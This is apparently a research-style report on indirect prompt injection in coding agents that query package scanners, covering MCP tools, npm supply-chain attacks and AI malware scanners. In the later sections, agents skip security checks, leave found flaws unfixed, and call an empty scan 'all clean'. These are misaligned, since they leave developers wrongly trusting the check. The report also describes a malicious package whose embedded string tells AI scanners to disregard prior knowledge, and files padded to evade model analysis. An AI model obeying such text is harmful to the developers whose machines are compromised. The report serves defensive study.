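# Prompt injection through tool outputs, and AI agents that query package scanners

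## Background: agents, tools, packages and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction from someone who has no right to give it. It became a practical security problem when developers began connecting models to tools, which are programs that fetch web pages, read files, run commands or send messages. A model with tools reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and it can act on what it reads. Coding agents, for example, write and test software on a developer's machine, and as they work they install packages, which are units of reusable software that other people publish. Some packages are malicious, so many agents can now query a package scanner, a service or program that reports known flaws, malware and other risks in a package. The model also reads the scanner's output, which may include text from the package's author.

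For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add a date-handling library to a web application. The agent finds a package and, before installing it, sends its name and version to a scanner, which returns a report. After reading the report, the agent installs the package, looks for a different one, or asks the developer a question. The developer may see only the agent's final message.

### The agent loop

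People in software have used the word "agent" to mean many different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he collected 211 definitions from readers before settling on this one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. A program around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result (the tool output) to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final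 answer.

The model's context is all the text it reads before its next step. In the date-library example, the context starts with general instructions from the agent's maker, definitions of the available tools, a note about the working folder and the developer's request. The model responds with a call to the scanner. On the next pass, it reads all the earlier text again, with the scanner's report at the end, and may respond with a command to install the package. On the pass after that, the context also includes whatever the installer printed.

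Tool outputs stay in the context after the model has used them. Codex starts each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one so that OpenAI can reuse earlier computation and save money. The scanner's report is therefore still in the context while the agent edits the code and runs the tests, and when the developer types the next request. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when the text grows too long.

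Codex also assigns a role to each item in its initial prompt, and the system's instructions take priority over the user's. The roles label the items but don't isolate them from each other. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the model receives one continuous sequence of tokens (word fragments), in which only special markers show where a user's request stops and a tool output starts.

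### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Some tools come with the agent, such as Codex's built-in tool for running shell commands. Most agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Because the standard is shared, a scanner company can build one connector that works with many agents. MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds probably account for a good part of those downloads, so the figure is better evidence of how widely developers have built MCP into software than of how many people use it.

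Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides MCP into three parts. The host is the AI application, such as a coding agent or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools or data and may run on the developer's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to four servers has four clients.

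The client mainly uses two requests, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. It sends `tools/list` to get a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a schema for the tool's arguments, and a tool description, which is text for the model about what the tool does and when to use it. The host combines the entries from all its servers into one list for the model. The client sends `tools/call` to run a tool and receive its output, which the host adds to the conversation.

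Tool descriptions and tool outputs both enter the model's context as text. The server's operators write the description, and the host loads it before any call, so it can influence the model even if the model never uses the tool. An output exists only after a call and depends on the arguments. It can also contain text that the operators didn't write, because a tool that fetches a web page returns the page, and a tool that reports on a package may quote the package.

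The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a tool to return free text, images, audio or structured data with named fields. A server can publish a schema for its structured results, which must then conform to it. Ordinary software can check such results more easily, although a schema that requires only a string allows any text in that string. The specification also recommends that servers return structured data as text too, for older clients. It recommends that clients pass a tool's own errors to the model, as they do successful results, so that the model can correct its request and try again.

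MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design, meaning the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's request. In the date-library example, the model normally determines whether to call the scanner and with which package name.

### Packages, dependencies and install scripts

Developers publish packages in a registry, a public catalogue from which others can download them. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Python is PyPI. The command-line program that installs JavaScript packages is also called npm, and an agent with shell access can run it just as a person would.

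A dependency is a package that a project needs. The date library becomes a direct dependency once the agent adds it to the project's list. If the library needs other packages, those are indirect dependencies, and each may need more. The installer works out this tree and downloads all of it, so a request for one small library can bring in code from several authors neither the developer nor the agent has come across.

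Packages can also carry install scripts, which are commands that the installer runs during installation. Their ordinary uses include compiling a component for the particular machine and downloading a large program, such as a browser for testing. But an install script is code from the package's author, and it can run before the developer has used any of the library's functions.

Until the summer of 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically. In July, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that version 12 skips dependencies' scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. Developers approve packages one by one, and npm saves the approvals in the project's `package.json` file, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explained in June. By default, npm prints a warning about unapproved scripts and continues the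 installation, according to Gooding (2026) in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, a post for the security company Socket. Gooding adds that pnpm, a rival installer, had blocked such scripts earlier. Older versions of npm still run them automatically.

The change came after a year of supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they obtain from others. According to Gooding, almost every worm and password stealer that hit npm from late 2025 onward ran at install time. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such packages, but one of the best-documented cases of the year closely fits the pattern.

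On March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a popular library for making web requests, and published two malicious versions. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), of the monitoring company Datadog, found that both versions added a dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose name imitates a genuine package's. Installing either version in the usual way also installed this package, though the axios code never used it. The security company StepSecurity concluded that the package's only purpose was to run an install script, which fetched a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The malicious versions were available for about three hours before npm removed them.

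Three hours is quick for a registry, but the attack itself took seconds. StepSecurity observed the malware contacting the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 15 seconds from installation to full compromise. The script then deleted itself and replaced its configuration file with a harmless one. United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that neither inspecting the installed folder manually nor running npm's own audit command would reveal the compromise afterwards. So by the time a developer checked an installed package, the damage was done and the evidence was gone. The case also shows that a check before installation has to include indirect dependencies, because the attacker's program arrived through the added package, one level below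 the library that developers had asked for.

npm's new default makes a later check safer against attacks like this one, because an unapproved script no longer runs. It doesn't stop malicious code in the library itself, which runs when the application first loads it. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reported on a package with millions of recorded downloads that didn't use install scripts. The same month, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described a worm in npm and PyPI that ran only when someone used the code normally. Such packages do no harm until their code runs, but a coding agent may run it soon after installation, because it often runs the project's tests right after adding a library.

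### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published several examples with OpenAI's GPT-3. In one, Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when Goodside warned in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks.

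SQL is a language for database commands. In an SQL injection, a program builds a command by pasting in text from a visitor, such as a username, and an attacker enters a username that contains another command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped language models could also take instructions and data as separate inputs, but one GPT-3 variant already did, and text injected into the data still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

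Many people have since come to use the term for any trick typed into a chatbot. Willison (2025) regrets this change in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, because the term originally referred to mixing trusted and untrusted content in one context. Security researchers generally use a different word, jailbreaking, for attempts to get prohibited content out of a model. The attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as Hofer and colleagues note. In attacks involving coding agents, the user is usually the victim.

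In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes hostile text in the user's message, for example to override the instructions of the company that runs a chatbot. In an indirect one, the text is in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses as places where such text can appear. It also points out that an injection in an agent can change which tool the model calls next, which arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results, as well as the wording of an answer.

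In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. The paper showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in data that a model was likely to retrieve, without access to the victim's conversation. The team tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built around GPT-4. They also classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, intrusion into other systems and false summaries. They proposed code imported from public repositories as one route for an attack, which is close to the situation of an agent that reads a package. Their qualitative demonstrations established that such attacks were possible on real products, but did not measure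 how often they would succeed.

Greshake and colleagues compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code. Installing a package can involve both. The install script or the library runs untrusted code on the developer's machine, and the package's documentation, or a report that quotes it, adds untrusted text to the agent's context.

A developer who wants a date library has little reason to worry about direct injection, since an attacker would need to write in the developer's place. Indirect injection is much easier, because the attacker only has to publish a package and get some of its text in front of the agent. Not every sentence in a scanner's report that reads like an instruction is an injection. Advice from the scanner to choose a newer version, for example, is the kind of help the developer wanted. But if the package's author wrote that same sentence and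 the report merely repeats it, it comes from someone the developer never authorized to advise the agent. The model may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether the advice came from the scanner or the package's author.

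## How an agent asks a package scanner about a package

A coding agent that adds a library to a project has to choose a package name and version. It often recalls them from the model's training data, which ends months before the agent starts work, while the registries change every day. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency and recorded which versions the agents chose. In the runs where the agent added the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. The agents chose no outdated versions of npm and PyPI packages, mostly because they used install commands that look up the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service in which projects list reusable automation steps by version, has no such command, and both agents wrote the version from memory. It was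 outdated in every run without the team's safeguard.

An outdated version isn't always dangerous. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) report that agents chose a version with flaws that were already public when the change was proposed for 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated. Humans did so for 1.64%. The agents and humans may have had different tasks, so this is weak evidence about who is more careful. In about 87% of the agents' cases, a fixed version already existed, and the agents could have found it with a simple lookup.

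It is less clear how often agents face the choice. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by agents added a new dependency. Singla and colleagues drew on the same collection and counted roughly 24,000 dependency additions by agents. One pull request can add dozens of packages, but the two counts are still hard to reconcile, and the 1.3% figure may be too low.

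### What happens in a query

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has chosen a date library and can reach a scanner through MCP. The call to the scanner is usually prompted by text in the model's context: the developer's request, the scanner's tool description, or a rules file of standing instructions that the agent loads when it starts work. The model may or may not make the call after reading this text. A developer can also set up a hook, a command that the program around the model runs at a fixed point, such as before every shell command, regardless of what the model writes.

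The agent sends the scanner the package's name, its ecosystem (the registry and language it belongs to) and usually its version. The call includes the ecosystem because npm and PyPI can each have a package with the same name but entirely different code. The agent doesn't send the package's files. The scanner's server looks up the name and version in data the company already has, such as published security advisories or the results of its own analysis, and returns a score, a list of flaws or a verdict. The host adds this result to the context, and the model writes the next step.

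The model usually decides what to do with the scanner's answer, and it may decide badly even when the answer is correct. In one of Sharma and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek looked up a database connector, found the newest release, and still chose a much older one "for predictability". GitHub's *Dependency Vulnerability Scanning Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, describes a similar problem. When a check ran before the agent committed its changes (saved them to the project's history), agents tended to mention the vulnerability in the pull request's description and leave it unfixed. GitHub recommends running the check after the commit, then having the agent fix what the check finds.

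### Three interfaces

Socket, GitHub and SafeDep (another company that sells protection against malicious packages) have each published an interface of this kind. The interfaces differ in when the agent is supposed to query the scanner and in how much is left to the model's judgement.

| | Socket | GitHub | SafeDep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `depscore` | `check_dependency_vulnerabilities` | `check_package_security` |
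| When to call it | When the agent writes or reviews code | When the user asks | Before every install command |
| What the agent sends | One or more names; ecosystem and version optional | Repository, plus up to 30 names with versions and ecosystems | One name and its ecosystem; version optional |
| What comes back | Five scores per package | Affected packages, severity, fixed versions | A verdict, short findings and an instruction |
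| Response to a bad result | Stop and ask the user | Report it and recommend a fixed version | Refuse to install and tell the user |

Socket's `depscore` gives each package a score for supply-chain risk, quality, maintenance, vulnerabilities and licence. In Socket's sample answer, version 4.18.2 of the web framework express gets 0.9 for quality and 1.0 for everything else. The tool description, which Glama's *Dependency Score Tool* reproduces in a directory of MCP servers, directs the model to stop generating code and ask the user if any score is low. Socket's suggested rules file is milder. If the score is low, the agent should consider another library or write the code itself. Neither text defines "low", so the model has to decide what counts as low. The scale also differs between pages. Anthropic's *Socket* (2026), an entry in the company's directory of connectors, gives the range as 0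 to 100.

Socket also accepts "unknown" as the version, which is convenient for an agent that hasn't chosen one yet. But the developer then can't be sure the score is for the version the installer will fetch. This matters when an attacker takes over a good package, as happened with axios, because the versions before and after the malicious one are harmless.

The server used to offer little else. In June 2026, *Socket MCP Adds Org Alerts, Threat Feed Review, and Package Inspection* (Tuckner, 2026) announced that the server now had seven tools, some of which list, read and search the files inside a published package. An agent can therefore look for a suspicious install script without installing anything. A tool that reads files also puts exactly what the package's author wrote into the agent's context, whereas a `depscore` answer is a package name and a row of numbers, with very little room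 for the author's own words.

GitHub built its scanner into its existing MCP server for working with repositories and opened it as a public preview in May 2026. It appears to have still been in preview in early December. The tool queries the GitHub Advisory Database, a public collection of security notices about packages, for malware and for flaws rated high or critical. GitHub instructs the agent to scan only when asked, which avoids needless calls, but a developer who doesn't think to ask gets no check from this tool.

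SafeDep, by contrast, gives the model the strictest instructions. Its tool description, as listed by Glama, says the check is mandatory before any of a dozen or so named install commands, and tells the model to refuse any package reported as malicious or critically vulnerable. SafeDep's *Malicious Package Protection For AI Coding Agents* gives a sample of the intended exchange. The agent asks about a compromised version of `eslint-config-prettier`, a popular code-formatting package, and receives the status "malicious". The agent then declines to install the package and lists three findings for the developer, including an install script that executes arbitrary code. The sample comes from a marketing page and doesn't show how often agents respond this way.

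The description also directs the model to always follow the "instruction" field in the response. This lets SafeDep give the model a clear next step, but it also directs the model to obey text in a tool output, which is the behavior that indirect prompt injection exploits. The risk depends on who can influence the field. If SafeDep's software fills it from a fixed set of sentences, a package's author can't insert text into it, but the agent can't check whether that is the case. In its directory entry for Socket, Anthropic includes a general warning that it cannot verify that developers' tools will work as intended or that they won't change.

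### What SafeDep learned from its first version

SafeDep arrived at this design after an earlier one failed. Its first MCP server ran the company's existing command-line scanner, vet, in a container on the developer's machine. SafeDep asked developers to add a rules file with instructions for the agent to check every package before installing it, and to treat a package as probably fake if it couldn't find a latest version. The server had one tool for each of SafeDep's existing APIs. *Why We Built a Hosted MCP Server to Stop Malicious Packages* describes what happened when SafeDep used this server with Claude Code on real projects.

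The scanner returned too much data for the agent. Looking up one package added full vulnerability reports, a dependency tree, licence details and analysis timestamps to the context, so Claude Code had to compress it repeatedly. After a few checks, the agent lost track of what it was building and began to make things up. The programs that had previously used the same data had no trouble with it because they had no context window.

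The calls were also unreliable. Sometimes Claude Code skipped the check and went straight to `npm install`. When the team asked it to check the security of the package `nx`, it might call the vulnerability tool with the wrong version, or with no version, which made the call fail. It might also call the vulnerability tool but not the separate tool for malicious packages. Developers can easily miss this last mistake because they see that the agent ran a check and found nothing wrong.

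SafeDep rebuilt the server as a hosted service with one security tool, which checks whether a package is safe to use. The tool returns a short verdict with enough evidence for the agent to block the package, allow it or ask the developer. Glama's listing also includes a second tool, `ping`, which only tests the connection. With only one security tool, the agent can't pick the wrong one, and the shorter answers leave more of the context for the task.

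SafeDep's account is plausible and useful to anyone who builds tools for agents, but the company sells the redesigned tool and gives no rates for skipped or mistaken calls before or after the change. The redesign makes the tool easier to call correctly, but it can't ensure that the model calls it.

In the new design, SafeDep revises the tool description and output format on its own server, so every user gets improvements immediately. This also means that the text that steers a developer's agent can change without the developer's approval, a drawback SafeDep doesn't discuss. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that providers sign and version tool descriptions to prevent unauthorised changes after a user has approved them.

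### Known vulnerabilities and new malware

SafeDep's original server had separate tools for vulnerabilities and malicious packages because the two require different methods. A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake in a legitimate package. After someone finds and reports it, an advisory is published with an identifier, a severity rating, the affected versions and, if one exists, a fixed version. A scanner can then compare a package's name and version with the advisory, without examining the code.

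Malware is deliberate and its author won't report it, so a scanner has to examine the package itself to catch it before it does harm. SafeDep describes a process in which software inspects the code without running it, runs the package in an isolated environment to see what it does, compares it with known patterns, and passes it to a language model. Human researchers then verify the findings. SafeDep presents this as a way to catch malicious packages when they are published, rather than a day later through vulnerability records.

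The two kinds of data overlap. GitHub's Advisory Database includes malware notices, so a lookup there can reveal a malicious package if someone has already identified it and added a notice. A new malicious package may have no record because nobody has reported it, the scanner hasn't analysed it, or the analysis missed the harmful part. In each case, the agent gets much the same answer as it would for a harmless package.

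The axios attack was over in about three hours, so a scanner can have very little time to flag a malicious release. An agent that queried an advisory database in the first minutes would probably have found nothing, and the version before the attack would have had a good reputation. A service that analyses new releases as they appear might have done better, but only if it finished its analysis before the agent's query.

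An empty result is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, and the agent's wording can hide this. In one sample dialogue in GitHub's instructions, the agent responds to an empty search with "All new dependencies are clean", then says more accurately that it found no known vulnerabilities. SafeDep has a stricter policy for agents that use its data feed directly. They should install a package only if both the automated analysis and the verification record explicitly clear it of malware, and should block the installation and ask a human if the query fails, times out or returns something invalid.

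A scanner can also use circumstantial evidence when there is no record. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* suggests confirming that the package exists, then looking at its age, maintainer and origin. These details can raise suspicion but don't prove that a package is malicious. Many legitimate packages are a week old and have one unknown maintainer, so the same work calls for checks that can tell suspicious packages from legitimate new ones.

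### Package names that models invent

Sometimes an agent asks about a package that doesn't exist because the model made up a plausible name. An attacker who predicts that name can register it and wait for someone to install the package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to a reference in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Slopsquatting is a variation on typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names and rely on human typing errors.

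The best-known measurements come from Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The commercial models had hardly improved on the best of their predecessors, but the openly available DeepSeek model, at 4.8%, had caught up with them. For the current version of the paper, from November, Churilov checked every candidate against the live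 registries and removed cases where the model had written a correct import statement for a package registered under a different name. These and smaller corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth compared with earlier versions.

All five models invented 104 package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. But an attacker couldn't register all of them. For example, four of the 16 npm names belong to a namespace that only one organisation controls.

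Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models produced them, only 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but researchers or defenders may have registered others to keep attackers from using them. Churilov had also accidentally published the list of shared names. This had no detectable effect on registrations, although the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. More worryingly, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

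Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from local coding models as invented. That rate, 21.7%, happens to match Spracklen's figure for open-source models, but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the share of names that didn't exist was nearer 11%. The other flagged names existed but had suspicious-looking metadata. Some of them closely resembled the names of well-known projects, such as `skimage` for scikit-image.

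These percentages don't measure how often agents install fake packages. Churilov tested models that answered a single prompt without tools, and notes that an agent that can look things up might avoid the problem altogether. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error from the installer and can correct itself. A scanner query gives the same information slightly earlier. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that also blocks the agent from adding a name that isn't in the registry and prompts it to choose a real package.

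All of these checks work best before an attacker registers the invented name. After that, the package exists, so looking it up seems to confirm the model's choice instead of exposing the mistake. The scanner then has to identify the package as malware, or at least flag it as very new.

### Where the query fits among other checks

Most of the ways developers controlled dependencies before agents could query scanners remain useful. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, so that later installations fetch the same versions and no package changes unnoticed. In January 2026, SafeDep researchers demonstrated the risk of such changes with a script that named a dependency but no version, a case that *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) analyses. When a reviewer read the script, the dependency was harmless or didn't exist. The dependency's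 author could later publish a malicious version, which the next run would fetch even though the script hadn't changed. No scanner could have caught this at review time because the malicious version didn't exist yet. A lockfile would have prevented it, but a lockfile doesn't check whether the first version was a good choice, and if that version is malicious, later installations will keep fetching it.

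A waiting period, or cooldown, helps protect a project from a malicious release before a record of it exists. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that the project doesn't use a release until it has been public for some days, which gives detection tools and other users time to find any malware. Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*. That wait would have kept the malicious axios versions out of a project.

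Cooldowns also delay good releases, including those that repair known flaws. Sharma and colleagues object to cooldowns for this reason, and their tool does the opposite, blocking any declared version or range that excludes the newest release. With it, 93% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 first declared an outdated version ended on the latest one. But during the axios attack, a rule of this kind could have steered an agent towards the malicious release. Neither policy is right for every case. A new release is more urgent if it fixes a serious, publicly known flaw than if it adds a feature. A scanner query can help an agent tell these cases apart by reporting whether the project's current version has a known vulnerability.

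Signed provenance shows where a package came from. The publisher attaches a cryptographically signed statement that links the package to a particular source repository and build process, and anyone can verify it. If a release lacks the statement that earlier releases had, an intruder may have published it from elsewhere. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the code is harmless, and attackers have published malicious releases with valid provenance.

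Many companies also scan dependencies in the build pipeline, the automated process that tests and assembles software after a developer submits changes. SafeDep argues that this is too late for malicious packages, whose install scripts have already run on the developer's machine. GitHub advises checking after the agent commits, but its advice concerns known flaws rather than malware. Such a flaw in a date library does little damage during development, and the team can replace the library before release. Malware may act during installation, so a check for it has to happen before the package is installed.

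In October, GitHub (2026) combined several of these checks in a package firewall, which is also in public preview and so far supports only npm. The firewall sits between the agent and the registry, and can apply a waiting period, look for malware and vulnerability notices, and detect when a package's provenance has weakened. The agent doesn't have to request these checks, because its downloads pass through the firewall.

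### How much a query can stop

A scanner that works only when the agent calls it has two chances to fail. Take a hypothetical case in which the agent makes the call before 80% of installations and the scanner recognises 90% of malicious packages. Out of 100 malicious packages, the agent never asks about 20. It asks about the other 80, and the scanner catches 72 of them and misses 8. In total 28 get through:

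1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% detection rate while more than a quarter of malicious packages still passed. A perfect scanner would reduce that share only to 20%, while an agent that always called the imperfect scanner would reduce it to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the agent always heeds a warning. If it heeded only 95% of warnings, about 32% of malicious packages would pass. It further assumes that the agent is no more likely to skip the check for a malicious package than for a harmless one, but attackers have an incentive to make it skip the check for theirs.

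The 80% is invented, and the true rate probably varies a lot between set-ups. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested whether coding agents notice malicious packages in setup instructions. When the researchers changed only the harness, the program around the model, detection fell from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30. The study recommends a gate that blocks the installation rather than a warning that leaves the choice to the agent.

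Calls can also fail because of sign-in problems. Socket's hosted server now requires users to sign in before any call, including package scoring, which was open to everyone in June. Glama's *Socket MCP Server* includes results from Socket's own tests in late September and early October. In those tests, sign-in to the hosted server failed in the code editor Cursor, and Claude Code could display "authenticated" before the user had signed in. A developer might then believe that the scanner was protecting the project when the agent couldn't reach it.

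Even a successful call covers only the package the agent names. SafeDep acknowledges that its server checks only direct dependencies, because the installer chooses the indirect ones. On the day of the axios attack, an agent might have asked about a harmless library that used axios, received a favourable and accurate answer, and then installed the malicious version of axios along with the library. SafeDep refers users to a separate program, PMG, to cover this gap. PMG checks packages as the installer downloads them and restricts what their code can do on the machine.

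## Malicious packages that address AI scanners and coding agents

Scanners such as SafeDep's use pattern rules, test runs and language models to look for unreported malware. A pattern rule searches the code for a known sign of malware, such as a command that decodes a long string and runs the result. A language model can often work out what unfamiliar code is for, even if the code matches no rule. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often run the language model last, after other checks.

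Text that never executes affects each of these methods differently. Comments and unused strings in a JavaScript file do nothing when the file runs, so a scanner that monitors behaviour has nothing to record from them. A pattern rule may match this text, but the text can't prevent the rule from matching something elsewhere in the file. A language model receives comments, unused strings and working code as one sequence of tokens, and any of it can influence the verdict. Comments often explain honestly what code does, so it is reasonable for a model to use them. But the package's author wrote them, so an attacker can write part of the scanner's prompt. The result is an indirect prompt injection against the scanner's model, which is usually different from the coding agent's model.

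### How well AI scanners work

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) tests a scanner built from several small open models. One model plans the investigation and writes the report, while others decode hidden code and look up suspicious web addresses. Ordinary software handles exact work such as decryption, because models tend to make mistakes with long random strings. The test used 500 malicious packages from a public collection and 2,500 harmless ones recently published on PyPI. Toda and Mori also ran two existing scanners on the same packages for comparison.

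| Scanner | How it judges a package | Share of malicious packages caught (recall) | Share of flagged packages that were malicious (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Hand-written rules | 85.4% | 67.5% |
| MalGuard | A classifier trained on which functions the code calls | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| CHASE | Several language models with tools | 98.4% | 99.6% |

CHASE never classified a malicious package as harmless. It missed eight because their analyses hit a 20-minute time limit, and all eight analyses succeeded within two more attempts. A typical analysis took about four and a half minutes.

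The difference in false alarms matters because most packages are harmless. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every known malicious one. At the rates Toda and Mori measured, GuardDog would raise about 600 false alarms among 7,300 harmless packages and 100 malicious ones, and CHASE would raise about six.

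These results may overstate CHASE's performance, since someone had already caught all the malicious packages it was tested on. CHASE also read only the Python files that run when someone installs or first imports a package. About 88% of malicious packages start their attacks in those files, according to an earlier study that Toda and Mori cite. Toda and Mori left adversarial testing to future work, so the 98.4% is little evidence of how CHASE would perform on packages whose authors are trying to mislead a model.

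Ryan and colleagues got much less consistent results from 13 models working without such a structure. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that catches all ten malicious packages in a sample but also flags ten harmless ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The models' average F1 scores across different prompts and settings ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. They missed few malicious packages, but in 51% of the configurations precision was below 0.5, meaning more than half of their alarms were false. Changing only the setting that controls how random its answers are raised one model's score from 0 to a perfect 1. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which often helps models, lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.23.

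The detection test had only ten malicious packages and 93 harmless ones, so each malicious package a model missed lowered its recall by ten percentage points. Twelve of the thirteen models were open, and many of those were small. The other, GPT-4.1, had the best average and dates from April 2025. Today's strongest models would probably do better. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages for human review. This seems sensible for the models they tested, which were also poor at identifying the specific behaviour that made a package malicious.

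Attackers can keep code from reaching a scanner's model by making files large on purpose. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a scanner may split a large file, cut it short or skip it. In June 2026, attackers hid their code in the package `ai-sdk-ollama` as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues show how a standard tool for disguising code turns a one-line program of six tokens into one of 790. On 512 large package files, the scanning set-ups they tested analysed only 69.1% to 85.7%.

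The team's program, CASHEWS, prepares a file before the model reads it. It decodes disguised code, separates out bundled libraries, keeps the statements that could affect risky operations such as sending data, and shortens long strings and names. The preparation raised coverage to between 98.8% and 100% and reduced the share of malicious files missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. It also cut the net cost of analysis by about a third. All four authors are affiliated with Socket, which sells an AI scanner.

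### A package that vouched for itself

In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that its scanner had flagged `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking tool. Version 1.2.1 contained an unused string with an instruction to disregard prior knowledge and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 package, versions* (2025) also interprets the string as a possible attempt to influence AI scanners.

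The rest of the package was ordinary malware. It had a copy of the real tool's documentation but none of its functions. An install script sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

Koi did not know whether the string had ever fooled a security tool. It made Koi's own scanner more likely to flag the package, because the company had trained the scanner to look for this kind of text. Legitimate packages seldom need to include claims that they are safe, so such text is a useful warning sign. Exceptions include packages that security researchers use to test models, and an attacker can always choose less obvious wording.

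The package also escaped notice because vulnerability databases were out of date, which probably protected the attacker more than the message to AI scanners did. The OpenSSF Package Analysis project had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases recorded that finding but didn't flag the new versions the attacker published afterward. npm removed none of the versions, and downloads were approaching 17,000 when Koi wrote its report. An agent that queried one of these databases about version 1.2.1 would have received an empty result, even though a closely related version had been on record for nearly two years.

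### Hades and the Shai-Hulud campaign

A more elaborate attempt followed in June 2026, as part of the Shai-Hulud campaign. The campaign began in September 2025 with a worm that stole npm maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* traces its later waves. In March 2026, the attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Build pipelines that installed Trivy without specifying a version then ran the attackers' program. In May, a group called TeamPCP published the worm's source code. Anyone could then use it, and it is uncertain who was behind the later waves.

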